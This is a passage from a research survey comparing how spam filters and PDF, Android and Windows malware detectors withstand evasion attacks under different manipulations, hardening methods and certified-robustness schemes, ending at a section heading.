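They then hardened one of the tree ensembles by adding, at every training step, images in which an attacker had changed up to 28 of the 784 pixels. Measured by the number of changed pixels, the new ensemble was the hardest classifier to evade, ahead of the nonlinear SVM. Under each of the other three distances it was easier to evade than the original ensemble, which was already among the easiest. The pixel-count ranking is not certain, because the reported figure is the best evasion found in an hour, and the solver was still searching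 for the smallest change after a day. The other three results are firmer, because any evasion the search found is real, so the new ensemble is at least that easy to evade.

Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, found a reversal among classifiers that nobody had hardened. They trained linear classifiers to tell 7s from 9s with a 1-norm penalty of varying strength, so that the classifiers used anything from 10 to all 784 pixels. Measured by the sum of absolute changes, the classifier with 784 pixels was three times as hard to evade as the one with 10. Measured by the largest single change, the one with 10 pixels was about ten times as hard to evade. (One sentence of the paper has this last result the wrong way round, but its normalised figures, which are the same as the raw ones for this distance, support the tenfold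 increase.)

The dual norms predict this, because sparse weights help against many small changes and hurt against a few large ones.

Bao and colleagues argue that raw distances are unfair to classifiers with few features. They divide each distance by the largest value it could take. For *f* features between 0 and 1, that is *f* for the sum of the changes, √*f* for the Euclidean distance and 1 for the largest single change. After this correction, classifiers with fewer features look safer under all three distances, on the digits, ransomware and PDF data. By the average of the three corrected distances, which they use as a single security score, the 10-pixel classifier is five times as secure as the full one but loses about 4.5% in accuracy.

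Whether the correction is right depends on what makes an attack difficult. Suppose a spammer must change three words from a dictionary of 10 to evade one filter, and ten words from a dictionary of 500 to evade another. The corrected distances are 0.3 and 0.02, so the first filter looks 15 times as secure, even though the spammer can evade it with fewer changes. The correction makes more sense if a second system checks for unusual inputs, because Bao and colleagues found that altered inputs differed more from genuine ones when the classifier used fewer features.

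The average also gives the most weight to the largest-change attack. If one of 100 features changes by 1, the corrected distances are 0.01 for the sum, 0.1 for the Euclidean distance and 1 for the largest change. The distances are in this order, or tied, for any possible change. Sparse classifiers do best against the largest-change attack even without a correction.

None of these experiments compared additions with deletions, because pixel values could go up or down. For a word-based spam filter, the choice among the first three distances makes no difference, and the largest single change is always 1.

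### Substitutions and automatic obfuscation

Some manipulations combine additions and deletions. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Li and Vorobeychik studied a spammer who replaces a word with another that serves the same purpose, such as "money" with "cash", or "clearance" with the misspelling "claerance". They grouped interchangeable words and changed the cost function so that replacing "money" with "cash" counts as no change instead of two, since the email still contains a word from the same group.

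The experiments tested attacks on the same classifiers under both costs: naive Bayes, a linear and a nonlinear SVM, and a neural network. The main test used emails from the Enron collection, with dictionaries of 5 to 1,000 words. The simulated spammer could send only a limited number of test messages, and went back to the original email if every evasion was too costly. Allowing substitutions greatly reduced the cost of evasion, and the gap grew with the size of the groups. A designer who used only the ordinary cost would therefore overestimate a filter's security.

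Under both cost functions, each classifier needed more words to reach its lowest error under attack than without one, so the design advice was the same. This seems to contradict Bao and colleagues, who concluded that fewer features are safer, but they divided the attacker's effort by the number of features and Li and Vorobeychik did not. Substitution increased the damage from attacks.

One of their remedies is to merge each group of interchangeable words into a single feature, so that a substitution no longer changes the feature vector. This is the same idea as replacing two counts of similar Windows functions with their sum. Merging worked well on the Enron emails, where it often beat training methods designed to resist adversaries, but it did relatively poorly on the Ling-spam collection. The designer also has to know in advance which words the spammer considers interchangeable.

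Automatic obfuscation goes further and rewrites much of a program at once. Demontis and colleagues tested their Android classifiers on about 1,500 malicious apps, each in seven versions produced by a commercial obfuscation tool. Developers use this tool to protect legitimate apps from copying, so it was not designed to evade the classifiers. Detection at a 1% false positive rate never fell below 90%. The most damaging method encrypted most of the app's code, which removed many code features but left the manifest nearly intact.

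Under obfuscation, the averaged SVMs and Sec-SVM did about equally well, while the standard SVM and the manifest-only Sec-SVM usually caught fewer apps. Sec-SVM had done much better than both the standard and averaged SVMs under the targeted attack, but here it did only slightly better than the standard SVM. Obfuscation changes many features without regard to their weights, so having a few heavy weights matters less, as with the SpamAssassin rules.

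### Attacks on working files

Most of these experiments changed the feature vector, not the file. Researchers call this a feature-space attack, and they call an attack that produces a working file a problem-space or realizable attack. The difference is small for word-based spam filters because, as Biggio and colleagues point out, inserting or disguising a word switches exactly one feature. For malware, a feature-space attack can be too generous, because it may allow combinations of features that no file can have, such as an added PDF object that does not make the file larger. It can also be too strict, because it may limit the number of harmless changes, although malware can carry any amount of useless content and still work.

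Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, tested how much this matters for PDF malware. Two of the detectors, SL2013 and its successor Hidost, use a file's structure, meaning the paths that link its objects. The third, PDFRate, uses content and metadata, such as the number of certain keywords. They built PDFRate in two versions, one with numerical features and one that records only whether each feature is zero.

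The main attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDF files. It receives the detector's score for each variant and makes further changes to the promising ones. It runs every variant in a sandbox, an isolated test computer, and accepts an evasion only if the file still behaves maliciously. Robustness was measured as the share of 100 malicious files for which EvadeML found no evasion.

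If robustness on feature vectors predicted robustness on files, hardening a detector on altered vectors should have protected it against EvadeML. The table compares the original detectors with three hardened versions.

| Detector | Original | Hardened on feature vectors | Hardened on vectors, with conserved features fixed | Hardened on EvadeML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
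| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2% | 100% | Not applicable | 96% |
| PDFRate, 0/1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For PDFRate, attacks on feature vectors were a good guide to attacks on real files. But EvadeML still got 30% to 38% of the files past the two structural detectors after they had been trained on altered vectors. Conversely, the 0/1 version of PDFRate withstood EvadeML without any hardening, even though the feature-space attack found so many evasions that hardening against it took several rounds. An attack on vectors can therefore make a detector look either safer or weaker than it is in practice.

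### Conserved features

Tong and colleagues traced the problem to letting the feature-space attacker change anything. They called a feature conserved if changing it alone would destroy the file's malicious function. An example is the path that makes a PDF file run a script when someone opens it. They found eight such features among the 6,087 of SL2013, seven among the 961 of Hidost and four among the 135 of the 0/1 version of PDFRate.

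Their method removes objects from working malicious files and checks whether the files still behave maliciously, because ordinary statistics cannot find conserved features. When the group forced a linear SVM to select eight features from SL2013's data, only three were conserved. Features that separate the classes well often reflect only attackers' habits, such as leaving out an author's name, and attackers can change those habits. Some conserved features are also common in harmless files.

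Forbidding the feature-space attacker to change the conserved features raised robustness to EvadeML from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost. An expert might have guessed that the features to protect were those related to JavaScript, the scripting language that many malicious PDF files use. That description of the attacker's limits is incomplete. Protecting only those features gave 100% for SL2013, better than protecting all the conserved features, but 53% for Hidost, worse than protecting none.

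A detector that uses only conserved features can perform poorly on ordinary malware and can still be evaded. The version built on SL2013's eight features resisted EvadeML on all 100 files, but it missed 11% of ordinary malicious files when it wrongly flagged 4% of harmless ones. Conserved features also depend on the program that reads the file. The group designed an attack that exploited a flaw in PDFRate's feature extraction, so that the extractor no longer recognised keywords that were still in the file. The detector based only on conserved features then caught none of the files, while the full detector that the group had hardened with those features held fixed caught 98%. The attack hid the features from the extractor without removing them, a change that the definition of the action set had left out.

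### Why withstanding a broader attack is not enough

The same study contains the clearest reversal on malware data. Besides EvadeML, Tong and colleagues used MalGAN, an attack that trains a neural network to choose which features to add and cannot remove any. Most of the detectors that resisted EvadeML caught none of the files that MalGAN had altered, while the detectors hardened on vectors with conserved features fixed caught all of them. The ranking of the two hardened versions of SL2013 therefore depended on the attack. The version that had learned from EvadeML resisted that attack on 96% of the files, compared with 87% for the version hardened with conserved features fixed, but it was highly vulnerable to MalGAN and did far worse than the other version.

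This result is possible because EvadeML does not always find the smallest change that evades the classifier. If it did, an attack limited to additions could never succeed with a smaller change, since EvadeML may add as well as delete and swap. EvadeML tries 48 variants per generation for at most 20 generations, takes its insertions from a fixed set of harmless files and uses only the detector's scores. It also has to produce a working file every time, whereas MalGAN changes only the feature vector. Tong and colleagues still count MalGAN as realizable because adding objects to a PDF file is easy.

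A designer therefore cannot always simulate the attacker with the broadest action set and treat the result as a lower limit for all narrower ones. This works for linear classifiers, where sorting finds the exact minimum. For nonlinear detectors and working files, a weak search through a large action set can miss what a strong search through a small one finds. The reversal for SL2013 therefore reflects both the permitted changes and the quality of the search, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

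### Feature vectors and files in studies from 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues suggested listing the manipulations that someone can carry out on real files and letting the simulated attacker use only those. The attacker may then miss the best theoretical evasion, but every evasion found corresponds to a real file. Turning a changed vector back into a file is harder. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) does this with an approximate mapping, so the resulting file may not have exactly the features that the attack on the vector called for.

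Researchers increasingly test the two kinds of attack separately. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition for Android malware detectors with a track for each. To qualify, a detector must wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless apps. On the feature-space track, the attacker changes 25, 50 or 100 of up to 1,461,078 Drebin features, and the detector with the highest detection rate at 100 changes wins. On the other track, the attacker alters real apps, again changing at most 100 features. Entrants on that track may design their own features, so a detector may rank differently on the two tracks because of its features rather than the attack.

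Comparing detectors under attack also requires attacking them on the same malware. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) warns against the common practice of attacking only the files that each detector already caught. Suppose that detector A catches 90 of 100 malicious files and an attack gets 45 of them past it, while detector B catches only the 60 most obvious files and the attack gets 24 past it. A still catches more files under attack, 45 to B's 36, but B looks more robust because the attack's success rate is 40% against B and 50% against A.

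The remedy in that study is to attack only files that all the detectors catch at the same false positive rate. Kantchelian and colleagues had likewise chosen 100 images that every classifier labelled correctly. However, the common set contains only the malware that is easiest to detect, so catching difficult files does not improve a detector's result. The detection rate over all malicious files, which Demontis and colleagues used, avoids the problem because a file that a detector misses from the start lowers its rate.

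Real files have also become easier to change. Gimenez and colleagues note that an attacker can add useless content to a program's file to alter almost any feature a detector reads from it. On Android, earlier attacks often failed because the altered app would not build or run. *DroidBreaker* (2026) reports an attack that adds or hides individual system calls, app modules, permissions and web addresses in working apps, at scale and with few side effects.

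Permissions are on that list, and Demontis and colleagues had assumed in 2017 that nobody could remove them. If attackers can hide permissions from a detector, the manifest features are less protected than the experiment assumed, and the main reason for using the manifest-only Sec-SVM no longer holds. The figures of two and fifteen changes are still valid for the attacker they simulated. Against an attacker who can also hide permissions, both classifiers would need to be tested again, and any positive weight on a permission would count as a weakness.

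## Training experiments: defending against one manipulation and testing on others

A security measure is useful only if it still separates good classifiers from bad ones after designers tune their classifiers to score well on it. Researchers can test this by hardening a classifier against one kind of manipulation and attacking it with another. If the protection carries over strongly, that would favour a single measure, because a good score against one attack would imply fair scores against the rest. If it carries over weakly, a classifier's score against one attack can't stand in for its score against another. So far, protection has mostly carried over between similar changes, but often not between insertions and deletions. In one study, training against insertions made classifiers easier to evade by deletion.

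There are two main ways to harden a classifier. In adversarial training, researchers attack the classifier during training and add the altered inputs, correctly labelled, to the training data. This protects only against changes like those the attack program finds. Verified training instead computes an upper limit on the loss that any permitted change could cause, and adjusts the weights to lower that limit. For a neural network with 0/1 features, one method replaces each feature the attacker may change with the whole range from 0 to 1 and passes these ranges through the network layer by layer. The final range contains every score the attacker could produce, so if the whole range lies on the malicious side, the input has a certificate. The computed range is usually wider than the true one, so an input without a certificate may still be safe.

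### Insertions and deletions in PDF files

In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to resist insertions, deletions or both, and tested every network against all of these manipulations. They used Hidost's 0/1 features, which record whether particular paths exist in a PDF file's tree of objects. In their data, the root of the tree has 42 possible branches, or subtrees, such as those for pages and metadata.

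For malicious documents, the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Pasting in pages from a harmless document is easy, but it can switch on up to 1,195 of the classifier's 3,514 features. Editing the metadata is just as easy and changes at most 4. If training assumes the attacker can change only 4 features, it leaves out most page insertions. Raising the limit to 1,195 would let the attacker change any third of the features, enough to make malware look like a legitimate document. Training against such an attacker drives up false positives, and two earlier attempts at adversarial training on malware raised them to 67% and 85%.

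Chen and colleagues therefore defined the subtree distance, which is the number of subtrees directly under the root that differ between two files. Pasting in a thousand pages and editing the metadata both have a distance of 1. They then set out five properties that a detector should have. A malicious file must stay flagged whatever the attacker does within these limits:

- delete anything in any one subtree ("delete 1"),
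- delete anything in any two subtrees ("delete 2"),
- insert anything in any one subtree ("insert 1"),
- insert anything in any 41 of the 42 subtrees ("insert 41"),
- insert anything anywhere ("insert 42").

These sets include many files that would no longer work, so a certificate covers more than a real attacker could do. The group trained on about 6,900 malicious and 6,300 legitimate files. For each property, the table gives the share of roughly 3,400 malicious test files that have a certificate.

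| Network trained on | False positives | Delete 1 | Delete 2 | Insert 1 | Insert 41 | Insert 42 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No property | 0.07% | 90.3% | 49.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Delete 1 | 0.33% | 99.8% | 89.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Delete 2 | 1.04% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insert 1 | 0.59% | 46.4% | 1.3% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Insert 41 | 2.30% | 18.0% | 9.8% | 92.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
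| Insert 42 | 1.93% | 62.7% | 6.1% | 91.9% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Delete 1 and insert 1 | 0.56% | 99.7% | 85.3% | 91.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Delete 1, insert 1 and insert 42 | 1.89% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 99.0% | 89.0% | 89.0% |

Training on one deletion carried over well to two deletions but did not help against insertions. Training on insertions made the network less robust to deletions. The ordinary network had certificates against one deletion for 90.3% of the files, while the network trained on "insert 1" had them for only 46.4%. This may be because a network trained to withstand insertions learns to ignore signs of harmlessness and rely on signs of malice, which an attacker can delete.

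The ranking of the networks trained on "delete 1" and "insert 1" therefore reverses between deletions and insertions, as it did for the two invented spam filters, but these are real classifiers on real malware. The ranking also reversed when the group attacked both networks within the same limits, so the reversal is not a side effect of the verification method. The first network withstood deletions on 99.9% of files and the second on 50.1%. Against insertions, the figures were 0% and almost 100%.

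The amount of change mattered as well as its kind. Training on insertions in one subtree gave no certificates against insertions in 41. Protection against the larger insertions also covers insertions in one subtree, because these are a special case. The networks trained on "insert 41" and "insert 42" should therefore do at least as well on "insert 1" as on the larger properties, so their lower figures on "insert 1", about 92%, must come from looser bounds in the verification.

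Training on a mix of manipulations protected against more of them. In the headline result, the network trained on "delete 1" and "insert 1" had an average of 92.27% of files certified over three properties ("delete 1", "delete 2" and "insert 1"), with 99.74% accuracy and 0.56% false positives. Among the 2,698 legitimate files in the test set, false positives rose from about 2 to about 15. Adding "insert 42" to the training gave some protection on all five properties but raised false positives to about 51 files.

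Which of these two networks looks better depends on which properties are averaged. Over the three properties in the headline, the network trained on two properties averages 92.3%, compared with 85.5% for the other network. Over all five, the network trained on two properties averages only 55.4%, compared with 86.9%, because it has no certificates against large insertions.

Adversarial training did worse than verified training on the same properties. A network trained on files with a whole subtree inserted still detected fewer than 10% of malicious files when an attacker could choose which parts of a subtree to insert. The training examples were among the changes this attacker could make, but they were not the most damaging ones.

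### PDF attackers with no limit

Chen and colleagues also tested their networks against attacks that were not restricted to the five properties. One attack followed the network's gradient and could switch any feature on or off. It got every file past the ordinary network by changing at most 19 features. The network trained on "delete 1" and "insert 1" still caught 7.38% of the files after 200,000 steps, about seven percentage points more than any other network. The network also trained on "insert 42" caught none once the attacker could change 68 features.

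Most of these evasions existed only as feature vectors. When the group rebuilt 495 real files from the vectors for each network, the attack rarely produced a file that was both malicious and undetected, and the networks withstood it on 94% of files on average.

An improved version of EvadeML, the attack that edits working PDF files, was a more realistic test. It eventually got every file past both the ordinary network and the network trained on "delete 1" and "insert 1". Evading the ordinary network took at most 133 changed features, while evading the hardened one took up to 475, and up to 21 times as many edits to the files. Training on two simple manipulations had made the network harder to evade, even for an attack that freely mixed insertions, deletions and replacements. This is fair evidence that protection against simple manipulations carries over to combinations of them, and it fits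 the group's reasoning that attackers build complicated changes out of simple ones.

The benefit disappeared when the attacker started with a harmless PDF file and planted malicious code in it. Of 250 such files the group made, the network trained on "delete 1" and "insert 1" caught none, while the one that had also trained on "insert 42" caught 50.8%. A harmless document with a planted payload looks much like malware with a great deal of harmless content added, so training on unlimited insertions presumably helped. The two best networks therefore ranked in opposite orders under the gradient attack and the planted-code attack. A designer who had only one of these results could have chosen the wrong network for the other attacker.

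### Classifiers that additions cannot fool

Monotone classifiers are the extreme case of treating additions separately, because adding features can never lower their scores. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) used over 1.1 million Windows programs to test how much this constraint reduces detection.

They first decided how an attacker could easily change each kind of feature. They dropped features that an attacker could easily switch both on and off, such as the network addresses a program contacts. They kept features that are easy to change in only one direction, and recoded some so that the easy direction was always an increase. Malware authors can remove a digital signature but cannot easily get one from Microsoft, so they set the feature to 1 if a given trusted company had not signed the program. An attacker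 can swap one packer (a tool that hides a program's contents) for another, so they used a single feature for whether a program used any packer. About half of the 200,000 features remained.

Incer and colleagues trained on programs scanned before each of five dates and tested on the 40,000 scans that followed, since a real detector has to classify programs that appear after its training. The monotone classifier caught 61.9% of malware on average at 1.0% false positives. An ordinary classifier with all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. They call the gap of 13 percentage points the "cost of security". The gap combines the effects of discarding features and of the monotone constraint, and they did not train an ordinary classifier on the reduced features to separate the two.

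A combined detector, which flags a program if either a monotone or an ordinary classifier does, recovered most of the loss. Without an attack, the monotone classifier caught 56% of malware, the ordinary one caught 69%, and the combined detector caught 73% at about 1% false positives. An attacker who can only add to programs can never hide the 56%, however much they add, but may be able to hide the other 17 percentage points.

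Neither figure covers deletions, which the study did not test, although Microsoft says in its explanation of monotone malware models that deletions are the way to evade them. Chen and colleagues measured this weakness on their PDF data with a monotone classifier of 100 decision trees. It resisted unlimited insertions on 99.0% of malicious files, with a false positive rate of 1.78%. It resisted deletions in a single subtree on only 7.7%, compared with 90.3% for the ordinary network.

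Deletions may matter less in practice if they break the malware. An exact search for the smallest evasion got every file past the monotone classifiers with at most 15 changed features, but none of the rebuilt files was still malicious, because the search had deleted the malicious code. The group then tailored an attack to this defence, moving the malicious code to another place in the file where it would still run, then deleting the telltale paths. This attack evaded the monotone classifier on every file by changing at most 10 features, while a similarly tailored attack on the network trained on "delete 1" and "insert 1" had to change at least 263. A measure for additions would have ranked the monotone classifier far above that network, although the monotone classifier was much easier to evade with moves and deletions.

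The monotone assumption is more natural for some data. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies it to execution logs, which record what a program does while it runs. New lines in the log can only raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious.

### Learning which features an attacker can lower

Incer and colleagues relied on experts to choose the features. Gimenez and colleagues tested whether a detector could learn to choose them from examples of attacks. Their framework, ERDALT, jointly trains the linear layer and the monotone classifier from their theory.

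They used 67,000 malicious Windows programs from 670 families and about 16,600 harmless ones, and kept the malware families in the training and test sets apart. They compared EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, with 40 features they picked by hand that are hard for an attacker without the source code to reduce. For each detector, they ran eight ready-made attacks on 200 malicious programs that it had caught. Robustness in the table is the share of these programs that the detector still caught under every attack. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random malicious program a higher score than a random harmless one.

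| Features and defence | Classifier | AUC | Robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMBER, no defence | Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| EMBER, no defence | Boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER, no defence | Monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 hand-picked features | Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| 40 hand-picked features | Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER without features that known attacks lower | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
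| EMBER, adversarial training | Random forest | 97.6% | about 95% |
| EMBER, ERDALT | Neural network | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| EMBER, ERDALT and adversarial training | Neural network | 85.5% | 100% |

The monotone constraint alone did not help. On EMBER, the monotone trees were slightly easier to evade than the ordinary ones, because attackers can lower many EMBER features. Most of the robustness came from the choice of features. With the hand-picked set, even an ordinary neural network withstood every attack, and the group considers a random forest the best compromise.

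ERDALT's monotone constraint improved robustness only when combined with its linear layer. A plain neural network had a robustness of 82.0%. The constraint alone reduced this to 71.5%, the linear layer alone raised it to 91.0%, and both together raised it to 96.0%. But a random forest did even better when simply trained without any feature that at least one known attack had lowered.

These results do not show how well the defences carry over to new attacks. Every defence learned from the same 1,033 altered programs, which apparently came from the same software package as the eight test attacks. Gimenez and colleagues acknowledge that ERDALT is limited by the quality of its examples. Both ERDALT and the feature selection assume that if an attack never lowered a feature in the examples, it never will. Each detector was also tested on only 200 programs, so the gap between 98.5% and 100% is three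 programs.

### Five guarantees for one spam detector

*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) shows when one guarantee also provides others. The study trained detectors of spam accounts on Twitter with guarantees that hold for every possible input, not only the test data. Training alternates between improving accuracy and repairing violations of the required properties. A solver searches for a pair of inputs that breaks a property, and training then rules out that violation. This repeats until the solver finds no more violations.

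They based their assumptions about manipulation cost partly on prices. In 6,125 offers on an underground forum, accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, while those with longer names cost $298. Accounts with more followers also cost more. The group treated eight of the 15 features, such as the number of tweets, as cheap to change, and set out five properties:

- Monotonicity: certain features can move the score only one way. For example, more followers can never make an account look more suspicious.
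- Stability: changing one cheap feature moves the score by at most 8.
- High confidence: changing one cheap feature cannot clear an account that the detector flags with at least 98% confidence.
- Redundancy: to clear such an account, an attacker must change features from at least two of four groups of cheap features.
- Small neighbourhood: changing every feature by up to a tenth of its standard deviation moves the score by at most 5.

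The group trained one detector for each property and tested every detector for all five. The detectors trained for high confidence, redundancy and small neighbourhood were also stable, and the one trained for redundancy had the high-confidence property too. Only the detector trained for monotonicity was monotone, and it had none of the other four properties.

The definitions explain much of this. Redundancy requires protection against all changes within one group of features, including changes to any single easily changed feature, so it implies high confidence. Training for high confidence limits how far an easily changed feature can lower the score to ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9, which is well within the 8 that stability allows. Protection thus carried over where one property was a stricter version of another, as it did from unlimited to limited insertions in PDF files. Monotonicity concerns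 the direction of a change, so limits on the size of a change do not provide it.

One detector could have all five properties. It caught 81.6% of spam accounts at a 2.4% false positive rate, compared with 87.0% at 2.3% for an ordinary detector with none of them. Broad protection therefore lowered detection by 5.4 percentage points and raised the typical training time from a minute to 29 hours. The guarantees are still five separate yes-or-no answers, each with its own action set and constants, so they do not combine into one number.

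### Three attacks on program files

The most encouraging evidence that a defense against one manipulation carries over to others comes from detectors that read a program's raw bytes. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues trained MalConv, a neural network, against three attacks that leave a Windows program working. In-place replacement rewrites instructions where they are, without lengthening the file. Displacement moves code elsewhere in the file and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing. The appending attack adds bytes to the end of the file, chosen to lower the detector's score as much as possible.

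Each attack used full knowledge of the network and ran for up to 200 rounds on each of 100 malicious programs. An attack succeeded if the program's score fell below the threshold at which the network wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless programs. The figures for displacement and replacement training are averages over several versions of the network.

| Network trained on | Success of displacement | Success of replacement | Success of appending | Detection without attack |
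| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attacks | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96.1% |
| Displacement | 14% | 15% | 65% | 94.8% |
| Replacement | 76% at best | 10% | No real gain | 95.4% |
| Appending | Moderately lower | 16% | 30% | 90.1% |
| All three | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91.2% |

Training against one attack protected against the others to varying degrees, but never made another attack markedly easier. Training on displacement and training on appending each helped against the other attack, although the two attacks change different parts of the file. Lucas and colleagues point out that both insert blocks of bytes chosen for their effect on the score, so a network that learns to discount such blocks resists both better. Replacement adds no blocks, and training on it gave the least protection against the other two attacks.

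Protection also carried over from smaller to larger amounts of change. Networks trained on displacement that lengthened the file by 1% did about as well against 5% displacement as networks trained on larger amounts. In the PDF networks, by contrast, protection against insertions in one subtree did not protect against insertions in 41. The two findings don't conflict, because the step from 1% to 5% is much smaller than the step from one subtree to 41.

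Training on randomly chosen displacements reduced the attack's success only from 90% to 78%, while training on displacements chosen to fool the network reduced it to 13%. Resistance to random changes is therefore a poor guide to resistance to deliberate ones, even when both are of the same kind.

The network trained on all three attacks was also tested on manipulations not used in its training, such as renaming or adding file sections. It withstood them on 49% of programs, compared with 23% for the original network. This suggests some general robustness, but the network still failed on about half of the programs, and some of the new manipulations occasionally broke the programs they altered.

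One attack's score would have only partly guided a designer choosing among these five networks. Every attack's score separates the network trained on all three attacks from the untrained one. But the network trained on appending is the worst of the four hardened networks against replacement, although it is second best against appending.

Greedy training takes less computation than training on realistic attacks. It overwrites the bytes that matter most to the network's decision, without keeping the program working. It made all three attacks less successful but cut detection from 96% to 86%. A follow-up, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, describes this training as fast but far less effective.

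### Training on many attacks and testing on new ones

Researchers on image classifiers met the same problem earlier, with attacks that use different norms to limit the size of a change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained networks against several of these attacks at once. These networks were less robust to each attack than networks trained against that attack alone. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) found a better compromise by merging the attacks into one that used, at each step, whichever norm raised the loss most.

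Later work has mostly looked for better ways to divide training among attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* describes the main approaches. One picks an attack at random for each step, another favours the attacks the network currently resists least, and others compute every attack at every step, which takes a lot of computation when the list is long. All of them need a list of attacks, and researchers measure their success on that same list.

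Tests on unseen changes are becoming more common. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) sets out a design that trains networks only against attacks limited in their largest single change, then tests them on 23 kinds of change across six datasets, including four attacks under each of three norms and ordinary disturbances. *Generalist++* (2025) reports that its networks, trained against attacks, also resisted unseen disturbances such as blurring and changes in brightness better than networks trained with earlier methods. This is a form of carry-over, but such disturbances are not chosen to fool the classifier, and the experiments with random displacements show how large a difference that can make.

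Studies of malware detectors often don't test against manipulations other than those used in training. *Phantomware* (2026) notes that EXE-scanner, a detector trained only on altered programs, was tested on the same attacks that had produced its training data. Phantomware instead generates varied synthetic malware, as numerical representations rather than files, so that the detector learns from a broader range. One of its tests uses programs altered to fool a version of MalConv without this training. An attacker who targeted the improved detector directly would probably fool it more often.

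*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) deliberately left some attacks out of the training of its spam filters for text messages. Protection transferred almost completely to unseen attacks of the same family, but a substantial gap remained for attacks on the text's encoding, such as replacing letters with lookalikes that the filter receives as different characters. A score for resistance to known misspellings would therefore predict resistance to other misspellings, but not to lookalike letters.

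Salman and colleagues found that combining several filters of different designs, one of them adversarially trained, narrowed the gap. The combination worked best when it flagged a message even if only a minority of the filters flagged it. This raises false positives, so they recommend different settings for bank messages, where losing a message is harmful, and for traffic with a lot of marketing.

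The clearest negative result comes from *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, which tests malware detectors that their operators retrain as malware changes over time. It uses two attacks: PGD, which makes small changes to the numbers that represent a program, and MalGuise, which searches for changes to the program itself. Training against either attack worked against that attack. Training on MalGuise gave no meaningful protection from PGD, and training on PGD did not consistently help against MalGuise in tests of 30 detectors. A larger PGD budget in training did not reliably help either. The study concludes that robustness belongs to "the model-threat pairing" and not to the model alone.

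That conclusion is broader than the experiment. PGD and MalGuise differ in what they change, in what the attacker knows and in whether the result has to be a working program, so the test cannot show which difference kept the protection from carrying over. Protection did spread among the attacks on raw bytes, which all produced working programs and used full knowledge of the network. Still, the failure shows that measuring a detector's resistance to PGD cannot replace testing it on real altered programs, even after the detector has been trained to resist PGD.

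## Certificates: guarantees for additions, deletions and edits

A certificate rules out every attack within its action set and budget, whereas a failed attack shows only that one attack didn't work. A poor search for attacks therefore can't distort a comparison of two certified classifiers, as it may have done for the PDF detectors attacked with EvadeML and MalGAN. Randomised smoothing applies more widely than the verified training of the PDF networks because it needs only the classifier's outputs. The designer's choice of random noise largely determines which changes the smoothing certificate covers.

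### How random noise yields a guarantee

For example, the designer of a spam filter with 0/1 word features can make many copies of each incoming email and delete each word from each copy with 80% probability, never adding words. The filter labels every copy, and the email gets the majority label. Designers usually also train the filter on such thinned emails, because an ordinary filter does badly on them.

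Suppose the filter labels 99% of an email's noisy copies as spam, and the spammer deletes *b* words from that email. The noise had already deleted those same words in a share 0.8^*b* of the original's copies, and these copies are distributed exactly like copies of the altered email. In the worst case, all the wrong votes (1% of the total) fall within this share, and the altered email's share of wrong votes is 0.01/0.8^*b*. That is 44% for 17 deletions and 56% for 18, so no choice of 17 deletions can overturn the majority.

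If the spammer adds *a* words instead, the noise deletes all of them from a share 0.8^*a* of the copies. These look like copies of the original, and the filter labels 99% of them as spam. Every other copy contains at least one added word. The noise never puts new words into the original email, so the votes on the original give no information about these copies, and the certificate has to assume that the filter gets them all wrong. The guaranteed share of spam votes is 0.99 × 0.8^*a*, or 51% for three additions and 41% for four. Even a unanimous vote could not certify four additions, because 0.8^4 is below one half.

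The largest number of changes that a certificate covers is its certified radius. This email has a certified radius of 17 for deletions and 3 for additions. For an attacker who does both, the guaranteed share of spam votes is

0.8^*a* × (1 − 0.01/0.8^*b*)

With two additions, the certificate covers 13 deletions, but with three additions it covers only 3. A single radius for any mix of changes would be 3, because four changes could all be additions, and the certificate does not cover four additions.

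If the noise added each absent word with a probability of 80% and never deleted any, the two radii would swap. But an email contains only a small part of the dictionary, so this noise would hide the email's words among thousands of others. A designer therefore cannot simply choose the noise that matches the likely attacker.

The radii are lower bounds because they are derived only from the filter's share of votes, and a particular filter may withstand far more manipulation. That share is estimated from a random sample, so the guarantee holds only with a high probability that the designer sets, such as 99%.

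### Separate radii for additions and deletions

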